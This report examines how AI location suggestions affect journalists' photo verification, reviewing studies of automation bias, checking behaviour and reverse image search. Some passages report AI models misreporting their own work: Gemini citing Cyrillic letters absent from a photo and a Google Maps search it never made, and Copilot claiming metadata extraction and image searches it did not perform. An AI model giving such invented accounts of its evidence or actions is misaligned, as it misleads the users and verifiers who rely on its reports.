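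This comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one, because Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to confidence levels but recruited separately for each experiment. The two groups had similar knowledge of the cities and similar general confidence, so differences in recruitment probably don't explain the whole result.

Verifiers might do better than these participants because they could open a map, which the participants could not, and would have a professional reason to get the answer right. But they might do worse if they start with the chatbot, because they would have no answer of their own to defend, whereas the participants had to commit to one before seeing the suggestion. A chatbot can also give several paragraphs of reasons, while the script gave none.

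The task also didn't test near misses, because it used two distant cities, New York and San Francisco, rather than similar places such as two Dutch seaside towns. Li and colleagues also didn't test confidence expressed in words, such as the "high", "medium" and "low" in the European Broadcasting Union's prompt. The experiment is good evidence that people take a stated confidence figure at face value and that this makes them less accurate, but its rates shouldn't be used as estimates for a newsroom.

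### Professionals and a suggested search area

The *GroundTruth* study by Venkatagiri and colleagues is much closer to a verifier's work. All 11 participants had located or verified images every week for at least a year. Three worked in journalism, and the others included a police investigator, a military analyst and a bank's intelligence manager. They tried to locate Street View pictures that had no obvious identifying signs.

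Each expert drew the scene as it would look from above and marked out a search area on a satellite map. The tool divided this area into cells, mostly 100 or 200 metres wide. Across all the sessions, 567 crowd workers compared cells with the experts' drawings, with three workers judging each cell. The expert saw their judgements on a heatmap as they came in. Cells were red if all three workers had rejected them and dark green if all three saw a possible match. The researchers had already narrowed each search to between 144 and 288 cells and told the experts that the right place was among them.

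That was true for ten of the experts. Six of them chose the correct cell, and the other four were between 100 and 700 metres away. They took about 14 minutes on average. The crowd eliminated 43% of the search area on average, but in three of the ten sessions it also eliminated the correct cell.

Those three sessions show how an omission error could arise. Most of the experts avoided the areas the crowd had rejected, except to check how the workers were doing. One consultant said of the red squares, "I didn't waste my time looking at that." Skipping rejected areas saves time when the crowd is right, but if everyone had done so strictly, three of the ten would never have looked at the right cell. Two of those three found the place anyway. One, a researcher, recognised distinctive features and found it in three minutes, before the crowd had finished judging that cell.

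The third, a newspaper director called Kim, came across a cell that the crowd had rated a medium match. She disagreed with the rating, then changed her mind and chose the cell. The right place was 400 metres away in a cell the crowd had rejected. Of all the sessions, this comes closest to a professional giving up a correct judgement because of a wrong suggestion. Kim had spent 25 minutes searching and wanted another hour to verify her choice.

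John, the military analyst, first made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct suggestion. The crowd had marked the right cell dark green, and he thought it might match, but he excluded it because some features looked different from the angle of the satellite picture. Near the end of his half hour, he chose another cell the crowd had marked dark green, 700 metres from the right one.

The experts all hid the colours when they examined a cell closely, and three, including Kim and John, did so specifically to avoid bias. They reasoned that if they found a match first, the crowd's agreement would be meaningful. One described taking a similar precaution with colleagues on a video of an Islamic State fighter, when nobody discussed even a hypothesis until everyone had finished. Kim and John still chose wrong cells, but they had hidden the colours only temporarily, and two people are too few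 to show whether hiding them helps.

This evidence doesn't establish a misuse rate. No expert searched without the crowd, because the researchers judged that a comparison would take more time than the experts had, so Kim might have chosen the same cell without the heatmap. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of three sessions. For example, it lists a reporter among those who found the right place by checking cells the crowd had marked as high priority, but elsewhere records that the crowd had rejected the right cell. A count of how many experts the heatmap helped would therefore be unreliable.

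### The search area that did not contain the place

The eleventh expert, an IT consultant called James, received a search area that didn't contain the right place. After six minutes he thought he had found it, but he said it would be difficult to confirm the location without recent, high-quality satellite imagery.

The heatmap gave him little warning that he was searching in the wrong place. His crowd rejected about 42% of the area, almost exactly the average for the other sessions. That left 84 of his 144 cells as possible matches, 8 of them dark green, and all 84 were wrong. Three workers comparing a drawing with a satellite picture can report whether the two look alike, but not that the whole search is in the wrong town.

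A verifier faces the same problem when an AI tool names the wrong town, such as Scheveningen for the photo from Noordwijk. The verifier looks along the seafront in satellite view for a hotel that resembles the one in the picture, and may well find one. By then the verifier is trying to identify the hotel and has stopped asking whether the town is right. James's session shows that an experienced person can settle on a match inside a wrong area, but not how often that happens. He also had better reason to trust the boundary than a chatbot's user would, since the researchers running the study had drawn it.

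The areas in the study ranged from 1.4 to 36 square kilometres. A suggestion accurate to within 1 km leaves about 3 square kilometres to search, so the experts' task was roughly what remains after a good AI suggestion. Their results are relevant to that last stage, not to the earlier choice of country or city.

### How far a crowd can stand in for AI

Three of the experts who missed, including Kim and John, chose cells that looked like the right one, and the crowd had also thought they looked similar. This kind of mistake probably carries over to AI suggestions, because near misses such as Scheveningen can also pass a quick visual comparison.

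People may weigh a chatbot's suggestion differently from the crowd's heatmap. The heatmap showed disagreement, offered dozens of candidates and came from people the experts had reason to doubt. One expert worried that paid workers would rush, and another that someone might sabotage a political investigation. Some experts also blamed their own drawings for the crowd's errors. A chatbot typically gives one place, with reasons but without showing any disagreement, and the user may not know what caused a mistake.

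Research suggests that people may give advice more weight when it comes from a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people move about 30% of the way toward advice on average, but about 45% when it comes from an algorithm. Those figures come from separate studies with different tasks, so the source of the advice may not explain the whole gap. Verifiers who have seen chatbots make ridiculous mistakes may also trust them less than the average participant does. The *GroundTruth* results can therefore show what kinds of mistake to expect, but not how common they would be with AI.

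### Whether expertise protects

Experienced verifiers might reasonably object that a study of people paid small sums on Prolific doesn't apply to them. A review by Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offers some support for this objection. Among the experiments it covered in which people received AI recommendations, often with explanations, nine showed automation bias and four did not.

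The four studies that found no automation bias all tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that resembled their real work. Five of the studies that found bias used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unrelated to their work. When experts did show bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the other studies came from participants who had no reason to examine the recommendations properly.

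That explanation is plausible, but the review can't separate the effects of expertise and motivation, because the experts in these studies usually had more of both. The tasks also differed. Many of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder and may make people rely on the AI more. Counting studies is also a poor way to judge the size of the effect, because a small study of busy specialists can easily miss a moderate one. Ziadeh and Knoche's subgroups add up to ten studies with bias, not nine, so the exact split is uncertain. None of the experiments in this comparison involved geolocation.

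Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias in 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, by asking them to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate beside them. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants had only ten seconds per image for half the images in each round.

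The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. The researchers counted serious mistakes using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a common kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert crossed this threshold to match the AI's estimate. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so AI advice coincided with the loss of a correct judgement in about 7% of assisted estimates.

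Members of the public in Li and colleagues' experiment also happened to lose about 7 right answers per 100 photos when the assistant's confidence was accurate. This doesn't mean they were as susceptible as Rosbach and colleagues' experts, because the tasks and the number of wrong suggestions differed. The experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong suggestions, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, not just those where the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold.

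The 7% probably includes some changes that the AI didn't cause. Nobody judged the images a second time without AI, and estimates that are typically off by 13 points will sometimes cross a threshold when people look again. Rosbach and colleagues consider these errors unlikely without the system's input, but confirming that would require a group that repeated the task without AI.

The same problem affects their measure of anchoring, which is a variant of the weight of advice:

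$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{first}| + |\text{final} - \text{suggestion}|}$$

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 20% and the final answer is 30%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. If the final answer is instead 50%, the pathologist has moved away from the AI's estimate but still scores 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25, so random changes between the two rounds push the score above zero. The average score was 0.51. A statistical model that accounted for direction gave similar weights, 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. This nearly even split is sensible if the AI is about as good as the expert. Worryingly, the anchoring remained, though weaker, when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own.

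A ten-second time limit raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 wrong changes across the threshold both with and without the limit, but their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under it. Newsroom verifiers can usually spend a few minutes on a satellite image, even on a busy day, but the result is still a reason to expect more reliance on suggestions during breaking news, when wrong locations also spread fastest.

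More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped people into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. That implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced bands, although only two people were in the lowest one. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a verifier's confidence after reading a chatbot's answer may be a poor sign that the answer is safe to trust.

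Relying less on suggestions is useful only if people mainly discount the wrong ones. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong.

These studies suggest that professionals doing their own work are less susceptible than the public, but not immune. For verifiers, the relevant skill is probably specific to the place. Someone who knows the Dutch coast can immediately reject a suggestion of Scheveningen, while an equally experienced colleague who has never been there has to rely on the same visible clues as the AI. Verification experience may help that colleague mostly by teaching them to keep checking.

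### The missing study

No published experiment seems to have given working journalists or investigators AI-suggested locations and compared their conclusions with those of colleagues who received no suggestions. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024) tested 60 people on a geolocation game, but it compared two ways of searching. Surveys such as BECID's record only what journalists say they do.

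A useful experiment would randomly assign verifiers to locate the same photos with or without suggestions. The photos would all have known locations and would never have been published online. Both groups would have their usual maps and search tools. The suggestions, prepared in advance, would include right answers, near misses such as a neighbouring town, and answers in the wrong country. Near misses matter most, because neither Li and colleagues nor the pathology study could test them.

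The researchers would also have to control what information the AI model receives. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of the models themselves, finds that they can falsely confirm a claimed location when the user adds a sentence such as "I took this photo near X". If some verifiers pasted in the caption and others didn't, they would receive different suggestions, and the experiment would partly measure their prompts. The researchers would also need to control whether the model may decline to answer, because a verifier who sees "unknown" has no suggestion to anchor on. In *GeoContext*, 43.6% of responses named no building when the instructions allowed it, compared with 1.6% when the instructions demanded an answer.

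The main results would be the disuse rate and a separate misuse rate for each kind of wrong suggestion, compared with the unassisted group's errors. Verifiers should be allowed to answer that they can't establish the location, since a newsroom can decline to publish and often should. A third group could give a first answer before seeing the suggestion, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice.

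Recording where people search on the map would show anchoring that can't be seen in their final answers, because a verifier who never looked beyond the suggested country and one who searched widely may both answer "not found".

Such a study looks feasible. For *Google as Journalists' Invisible Research Assistant?*, De Haan, Goutier and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on Google use with 73 journalists inside Dutch newsrooms. If the effect of AI suggestions were as large as the gap in Li and colleagues' first experiment (28% against 41%), researchers would need about 200 answers to wrong suggestions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If each verifier worked on six photos with wrong suggestions, that would mean about 34 people per group, or 68 in total. The real number would be somewhat higher because answers from the same person tend to be alike, and a third group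 or separate results for near misses would raise it further.

Recruiting verifiers may be easier than getting them to behave normally. A verifier who knows that some suggestions are deliberately wrong will probably check every suggestion more carefully than usual. Researchers could reduce this effect by mixing the test photos into several weeks of routine work, with participants' consent, and by keeping wrong suggestions about as common as they are in the tools newsrooms use.

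## Whether checking becomes shorter or shallower

Verifiers who describe using AI to locate photos mostly say they check its suggestions. Checking protects them only if it could still reveal that a suggestion is wrong. A suggestion might lead verifiers to check less often, for instance by skipping the satellite view. They might also open the satellite view but only glance at it, or study it closely but look only for details that fit the suggested place.

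| Change in checking | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Fewer checks | People spend less time and open fewer sources than people who saw no suggestion |
| Weaker checks | People open as many sources but catch fewer wrong suggestions |
| Checks that only seek confirmation | People's searches nearly all name the suggested place, and they examine few rival places |

Time is the easiest of these measures to record, but also the easiest to misread. A verifier who gets the right street from a chatbot may need only five minutes to match it properly. Faster checking is a problem only if people also catch fewer errors, so a study has to include suggestions that the researchers know to be wrong.

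Nobody seems to have timed professional verifiers checking an AI location suggestion. The human experiments described here used members of the public or people with university backgrounds, who answered factual questions or checked documents. The geolocation evidence comes from tests of AI models.

### Many people check, but not where it matters

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes two earlier comparisons that suggest people look things up less when they have AI. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people answering medical questions checked other sources less when they had AI, and did worse than people without it. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT users visited fewer websites during a search task than Google users, but performed just as well. Fewer checks can therefore be harmless, at least when the tool's answers are good enough.

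Yazan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 199 people from Prolific. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could search the web, question the chatbot or use anything else they liked, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

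Over-reliance persisted even though 87% of participants used at least one checking tool. That figure includes people who only asked the same chatbot a follow-up question, which is not an independent check. About 72% opened at least one other page at some point in the experiment, but on any single question, more than a third of participants opened none.

Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots opened fewer. Participants were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened them more often when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot, but such hunches can be unreliable, as 澎湃新闻 found with photos.

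The odds of a correct final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, even after the researchers accounted for trust and the amount of checking. Part of that gap exists because correct chatbot answers helped participants. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how large that part is, or whether the chatbot reduced checking.

Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers. Yazan and colleagues think the chatbot's answer anchored people's checks, so they were satisfied with one page that agreed with it. This is plausible because participants often said they looked for agreement between sources. However, the extension recorded only which pages people opened, not what they typed or read there.

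The choice of questions is another possible explanation. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so even a careful search could turn up pages that repeated them. For the question about plant species, a Wikipedia page supported the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, over the right one, Colombia. Verifiers face the same problem when dozens of pages have copied a false caption.

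People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as a way to check. But individuals did no better on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so people who seek a second AI opinion may do better for reasons other than the opinion itself. Two AI tools can also make the same mistake about a location, as Grok and Le Chat did when they both placed the photo of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen.

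### What an explanation does to a check

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence that checks can become weaker. They asked 162 people from Prolific to judge whether AI-generated answers about three science articles were correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the whole article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and another against an AI's written explanation. The researchers excluded articles for which people had barely opened this material, so the results cover only cases where people had looked at it.

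The researchers told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify each answer, although for some wrong answers it explained the error instead.

| Material for checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers people accepted | Misuse rate (estimate) | Disuse rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
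| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The misuse and disuse rates can be calculated from the acceptance and accuracy figures that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Compared with the whole article, the explanation cut checking time by almost half and more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

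This barely showed in overall accuracy. People judged 85.7% of answers correctly with the whole article and 80.8% with the explanation, which was not a reliable difference. The explanation group accepted many more wrong answers but rejected very few right ones, and felt just as sure of its judgements. An editor who tracked only how often verifiers were right might not notice that they had become much worse at catching errors.

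The three paragraphs also saved time, but they didn't make people worse at catching errors. Irons and colleagues suggest this is because the paragraphs provided only evidence, so people had to decide for themselves, while the explanation also included a recommended decision. However, people with the paragraphs rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer.

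People shown the explanation trusted it no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group with the whole article. A verifier might similarly be unimpressed by a chatbot's reasons and still have more trust in the location it gives.

When people checked short facts, such as where a study took place, the material they were given made no reliable difference to their accuracy. When they checked summaries and lists, they were more accurate with the whole article than with the explanation. A photo's location is a short fact, but the evidence for it is usually spread across signs, buildings and landscape, so checking it is probably more like checking a summary.

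These participants had little personal stake in the answers, and the explanation group could not open the article. Verifiers can always open a map, but the experiment shows what can happen when they rely on the chatbot's reasons instead.

### Asking AI first or looking first

People who use AI and manual tools together use them in different orders. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 university-affiliated people checked statistical claims in an article about films using the researchers' browser extension, which offered an automatic fact-checker, a chatbot, a table of the data and a tool for making charts. Nine mainly asked AI first and then confirmed its answer themselves. Six mainly started with the data and used AI as a supplement, and four used both side by side. Many changed their approach along the way.

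Participants checked the AI fairly actively, opening the chart tool 55 times after the automatic fact-checker had finished. But they recognised misleading claims in only 15 of 29 verdicts (52%), compared with 12 (41%) for the automatic fact-checker. Both mostly labelled the rest as verified. Participants' average confidence across all their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7.

Most of the misses came from one claim. The article correctly reported that dramas had the highest average rating, and concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Charting the ratings confirms the statistic but can't establish the conclusion. A verifier can make the same mistake by finding a pier in the suggested town and assuming it is the one in the photo.

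This study can't show that asking AI first makes people check less carefully. Participants chose their own order, the groups were tiny, and Thinh and colleagues don't compare the groups' accuracy. They report an average of 33.6 seconds per verdict, but sessions averaged 24 minutes for six verdicts, so the 33.6 seconds probably covers only the final decision. Testing whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion would require an experiment that assigns the order.

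### Giving up on "I don't know"

A verifier should be willing to report that they can't locate a photo when it shows too little, such as only a beach and some sky. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically.

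The researchers deliberately chose questions about details that online text rarely mentions, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered them wrong. People who followed the AI therefore could not be said to be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Newer models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on five of the six questions. The results therefore show how people respond to a fluent wrong answer, not how much harm AI usually does.

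When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

For a newsroom, the rise in wrong answers matters even more than the loss of right ones. In Study 3, people without AI got 28% of the questions right, declined to answer 32%, and got 40% wrong. With AI, they got 11% right, declined only 2%, and got 87% wrong. Many of the extra errors replaced an "I don't know", which would have kept a newsroom from publishing a false location.

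Small financial incentives helped a little. When people in Study 3 gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with AI consulted it less, got 16% of questions right and declined to answer 8%. People without AI declined 41% under the same rules. Journalists have more at stake because mistakes can damage their reputations, but nobody has tested whether that would make those using AI decline as often as those without it.

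The last experiment is relevant to search engines that put an AI answer above the results. When no money was at stake, people who saw the AI's answer without asking for it declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anywhere else, so their experiments can't show whether people checked less, checked badly or didn't check at all. Their participants also had to remember or look up a detail from a film, whereas a verifier has the photo on screen and can compare the AI's suggestion with it.

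### Why a model's reasons can mislead

That comparison often starts from the model's own reasons, which may not match the photo. *GeoRC* measures how far models' reasons differ from experts'. Three top GeoGuessr players, including Casapu, wrote 800 explanations covering 500 Street View scenes. The researchers asked models to locate the same scenes and explain their answers, and compared their evidence with the players'.

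The score runs from 0 to 100. It combines how much of the model's evidence the player also cited with how much of the player's evidence the model found. Players compared with one another averaged only 56.7, because several good clues can lead to the same place. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models, at 43.7. A baseline language model that was given the location but not the picture scored 18.1, and four small open models did only slightly better, at 22 to 29.

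The leading models were much closer to the players at naming the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91% of the scenes, compared with 90% to 97% for the players. Its explanations, however, scored only 43.4, so a correct location is poor evidence that the model's reasons for it are sound.

These scores are only a rough measure of quality, and the individual mistakes are more informative. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.69) with those the players gave. The players also used clues that a verifier wouldn't have, such as the look of the Street View car.

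Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine. Its reasons included faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, which were not in the picture, and a Google Maps search, although it had no access to any tools. It placed another scene, from Czechia, in Germany, citing a white roadside post with an orange reflector as distinctively German. The post was in the picture, but it did not identify the country. Another model, Llama 3.2, cited a blue sky with white clouds as a sign of the Australian state of Victoria, although such skies are common almost everywhere.

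A checker therefore has to ask whether the feature is in the photo and, separately, whether it is rare outside the suggested place. Looking at the photo would expose the imaginary Cyrillic letters, but catching the mistake about the Czech post would require knowing what roadside posts look like in neighbouring countries. *GeoRC* instructed its players to describe a post's reflector and cap and list the countries that use it, instead of just calling it "an Austria bollard", because other people can verify a description more easily.

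The models also tended to state their conclusion first and then give reasons for it. Five reasons given this way are not five separate pieces of evidence, because they may all depend on the same initial guess. If a model had guessed a different country, it might have given five reasons for that one.

Invented details can also cause under-reliance. A verifier who notices that the Cyrillic letters cited by the AI aren't in the photo might also reject its correct answer, Ukraine. The verifier has good reason to discard the letters as evidence, but still needs to check the location separately.

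*GeoRC* mostly tested models from 2025, and current ones may give better explanations. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer system, GeoSkill, scored 63 for how much of the players' evidence its explanations covered, compared with 38 to 48 for the leading general models in the original test. The newer paper also describes earlier systems that reached the right answer through faulty logic, so the problem wasn't confined to a few isolated examples.

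### How a wrong place survives a check

Suppose a chatbot suggests Scheveningen for the beach photo from Noordwijk, and a verifier opens the satellite view of Scheveningen's seafront. That view shows only Scheveningen, so it cannot show the verifier that another town fits better.

The verifier then compares the obvious features. The beach, hotel and Ferris wheel all match, but the pier is missing. The verifier decides that the camera angle must be hiding the pier, or that someone has moved the wheel since, and accepts the wrong town.

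Excusing a mismatch can be correct. In the *GroundTruth* study, the military analyst John rejected the right place because some features looked different from above, although the viewing angle was a good explanation for the difference. The mistake is accepting such an explanation without testing it. For example, historical satellite images could show whether Scheveningen's wheel had ever stood among dunes.

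The verifier might instead ask a chatbot to confirm the place. *GeoContext* asked five models whether a photo was taken within 150 metres of a claimed location. It scored them using d′, which is 0 for a model that can't tell true claims from false ones and rises as the model gets better at it. No model reached 1, and even a model with a d′ of 1 and no leaning toward yes or no would accept about 31% of false claims. When the models accepted a false claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases.

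Telling two towns apart may be easier than judging a distance of 150 metres. Still, a chatbot's confident "yes" is weak support for an exact location, and it doesn't add other possible places to the search.

Probability helps explain why matching features can be so unconvincing. Imagine that a verifier is 60% sure of the suggested town, and that all the rival towns together account for the other 40%. The verifier then notices a clue that appears in 90% of images from the suggested town and 60% of images from its rivals. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives:

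$$P(\text{town} \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.90}{0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.54}{0.78} \approx 69\%$$

Out of 100 such photos, 60 would come from the suggested town, and 54 of those would show the clue. Another 24 photos with the clue would come from rival towns. Seeing the clue therefore raises the verifier's belief in the suggested town only from 60% to 69%, even though the clue fits that town very well.

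Now suppose that the clue appears in 90% of images from the suggested town but only 1% from its rivals:

$$P(\text{town} \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.90}{0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.54}{0.544} \approx 99\%$$

The clue fits the suggested town equally well in both examples, but it appears elsewhere more often in one than in the other. A verifier who looks only at the suggested town won't find that out.

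Collecting several common clues helps less than it seems. Four clues like the one in the first example would raise belief from 60% to 88% only if they were independent of one another. Seaside towns with large hotels often have promenades too, so finding a promenade after a hotel adds little. Verifiers may also count evidence twice. If a verifier is 60% sure because the chatbot recognised a beach and a Ferris wheel, finding the same beach and wheel in the photo shouldn't make them any surer.

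A mismatch can outweigh several matches. Suppose the verifier is 69% confident in the suggested town and then notices a detail that appears in 5% of images from that town and 50% of images from the other candidate places. Their confidence should fall to about 18%. If they explain the detail away, they in effect treat it as equally likely in either case and stay at 69%.

Casapu's photo of the road in Galicia shows the value of a clue that other possible locations lack. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, the trees looked like a eucalyptus forest, which fitted both Galicia and northern Portugal. The Spanish signposts settled the location, which more eucalyptus could not have done because it fitted both places.

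## How this compares with reverse image search and first guesses

People were matching photos to the wrong places long before AI could suggest locations. A verifier can settle on a first guess, or on a caption found through reverse image search. If those mislead as often as a chatbot does, a newsroom that is careful only about AI will miss many of the wrong locations.

### Fixing on a first guess

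In *An Exploratory Study of Human Performance in Image Geolocation Tasks* (2016), Mehta, North and Luther watched 15 people locate Street View scenes in GeoGuessr and asked them to think aloud. Nine were experienced players who had played an average of 125 games, and six were novices, mostly students. They had 20 minutes per scene and could use search engines, but no AI tool suggested a location.

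The experienced players' guesses were 28 km off on average and took 11.6 minutes. The novices' guesses were 286 km off and took 17.3 minutes. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the novices made only 12 guesses in total and the two groups saw partly different scenes. A single guess 1,000 km off would add about 80 km to the novices' average.

One novice did make a mistake of that kind. Everyone had to locate the same scene in Nevada, and he became fixated on Colorado. He later misread a sign for Route 401 as Route 40, which runs through Colorado, and this strengthened his belief even though the sign bore the outline of Nevada. He lost time and finished far from the right place.

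Nobody had suggested Colorado to him, but his mistake looks just like anchoring on a suggestion. He examined the best evidence in the scene and still misread it as support for his guess. Signs in Street View are often blurry, so the guess may not have caused the misreading, but it gave him no reason to look again.

One of the experienced players began with a worse guess. She thought the Nevada landscape looked like Australia, then noticed a road sign on the right-hand side of the road, which ruled Australia out. A speed limit of 25 seemed too slow for kilometres per hour, so she changed her guess to the United States. Her first guess did no harm because she dropped it as soon as a clue contradicted it.

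A first guess can also shape what people search for. A novice who had narrowed a Cape Town scene to South Africa looked up a phone prefix by typing "dialing code 082 south africa", so her query already contained the answer she wanted to test. She found the operator Vodacom, which serves dozens of African countries. Her guess was right, but Mehta and colleagues note that the result reinforced it without telling her anything new.

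The study gives examples of fixation but doesn't report how often it happened, and none of its participants took part as professional verifiers. It can't show whether a hunch is harder to drop than an AI suggestion.

### What a reverse image search returns

A reverse image search normally gives the verifier a list of web pages, from which they have to work out the location themselves. Columbia Journalism Review explains that Google's image search and TinEye, a search engine for pictures, make a digital fingerprint from an image's colours, shapes and textures and look for matches in their databases. For the photo of the Valencia floods that Grok placed in Venice, Google's image search found news articles that had run the same picture, many of them with a clear credit to the photographer. A match like that is stronger evidence than any reasoning about number plates. Verifiers have the most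 reason to ask a chatbot when nobody has put the image online before, because the search then has nothing to match.

Search results can anchor a verifier too, most obviously when many people have copied a false caption. Suppose a search for the beach photo from Noordwijk returns forty pages with the caption "Scheveningen" and one with "Noordwijk". If all forty copied the same post, the verifier has two conflicting claims, not forty against one.

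Reverse image search at least shows the user when captions for the same photo disagree. Snopes' *A Guide To Performing Reverse Image Searches* treats differing captions as a sign that someone is lying, and recommends finding the photo's original source. Full Fact was similarly cautious with the video from Java. It treated the TikTok location tag as an unconfirmed claim that conflicted with another account's, until the street matched a map.

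A lookalike is harder to spot. Google returns similar images as well as copies, so a verifier may find a real page with an accurately captioned photo of a different seafront hotel.

Verifiers can also mistake an older use of an image for its origin. They look for the earliest copy because it often comes from whoever took the picture, but the dates in search results are easy to misread. TinEye says its "first found" date is the day its crawler, the program that collects web pages, first found the image. In TinEye's own example, a photo from July 2008 had no match before October 2009. A picture with a recent date may therefore still be old, although an old date can show that it isn't from this week. The oldest page in the results may have copied both the picture and a false caption from a page the crawler hadn't reached. Dates in Google's "About this image" need even more care, because Google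 says they may refer to visually similar images.

### Errors that began with a search result

A misread date led Facebook users to claim in May 2020 that MailOnline had passed off a 2016 photo of the British politician Jeremy Corbyn as a new one from lockdown. According to Full Fact's *No, the Mail didn’t use an old photo of Jeremy Corbyn* (2020), some of them had run a reverse image search, which showed the photo alongside a Daily Mail article from November 2016. That article was about a wildlife photographer, and the new photo had probably appeared in the page's sidebar, which advertises recent stories. Other pictures posted that day in 2020 showed Corbyn in the same green T-shirt and orange gloves.

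The mistake recurred in March 2026 with a photo of Benjamin Netanyahu. The Israeli prime minister's account had posted it, saying it showed him ordering a strike on Iranian officials. Users on X pointed to a search result dated 4 February, before the war began, as proof that his office had reused an old picture. Malashenko (2026), in *Posts Do NOT Prove Netanyahu Photo Of Iran Strike Order Predates Feb. 28, 2026*, traced the result to a Haaretz article about Spain. The stories at the bottom of that page changed during the day, and one of them had used the photo. A better clue was available in another tab, where Google's "About this image" feature put the picture's age at less than a month.

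Members of the public made both errors, and some of them may have wanted to catch out the newspaper or the politician. The errors also concern dates, so they are only indirect evidence about professionals locating photos. But the same reasoning could easily misplace a picture. If the old article had been about a fire in Barcelona, someone might have concluded that the photo came from there. In both actual cases, anyone who opened the page could see that the article had nothing to do with the photo.

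Professionals have made a comparable mistake with location tags. First Draft's *Why geolocation isn’t always the best test of an image* quotes the journalist Andy Carvin, who describes how a major international broadcaster aired a montage of images geotagged to Sana'a in the first days of the Saudi campaign in Yemen. Carvin's followers recognised them as photos from Gaza the year before. The false location came from the tags rather than from an AI model or image search, and a reverse image search might have exposed the error by finding the earlier copies.

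Nobody seems to have measured how often reverse image search results mislead professional verifiers, and published fact-checks are a poor source of evidence. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checks about misleading images and other media, found that those mentioning a reverse image search almost always reported a successful one. Fact-checkers presumably have little reason to write up searches that found nothing or misled them.

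### Comparing a search result with an AI answer

A search result is usually easier to trace than an AI answer, because it comes with a page the verifier can open. An AI answer may contain only a place and some reasons, and it may also describe a search that never happened. When Columbia Journalism Review's testers asked Microsoft's Copilot about a photo of the Myanmar earthquake, it claimed to have extracted metadata, run the picture through three reverse image search tools and consulted US copyright records. The file was a screenshot with no such metadata, and Copilot wrongly identified the photo as Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

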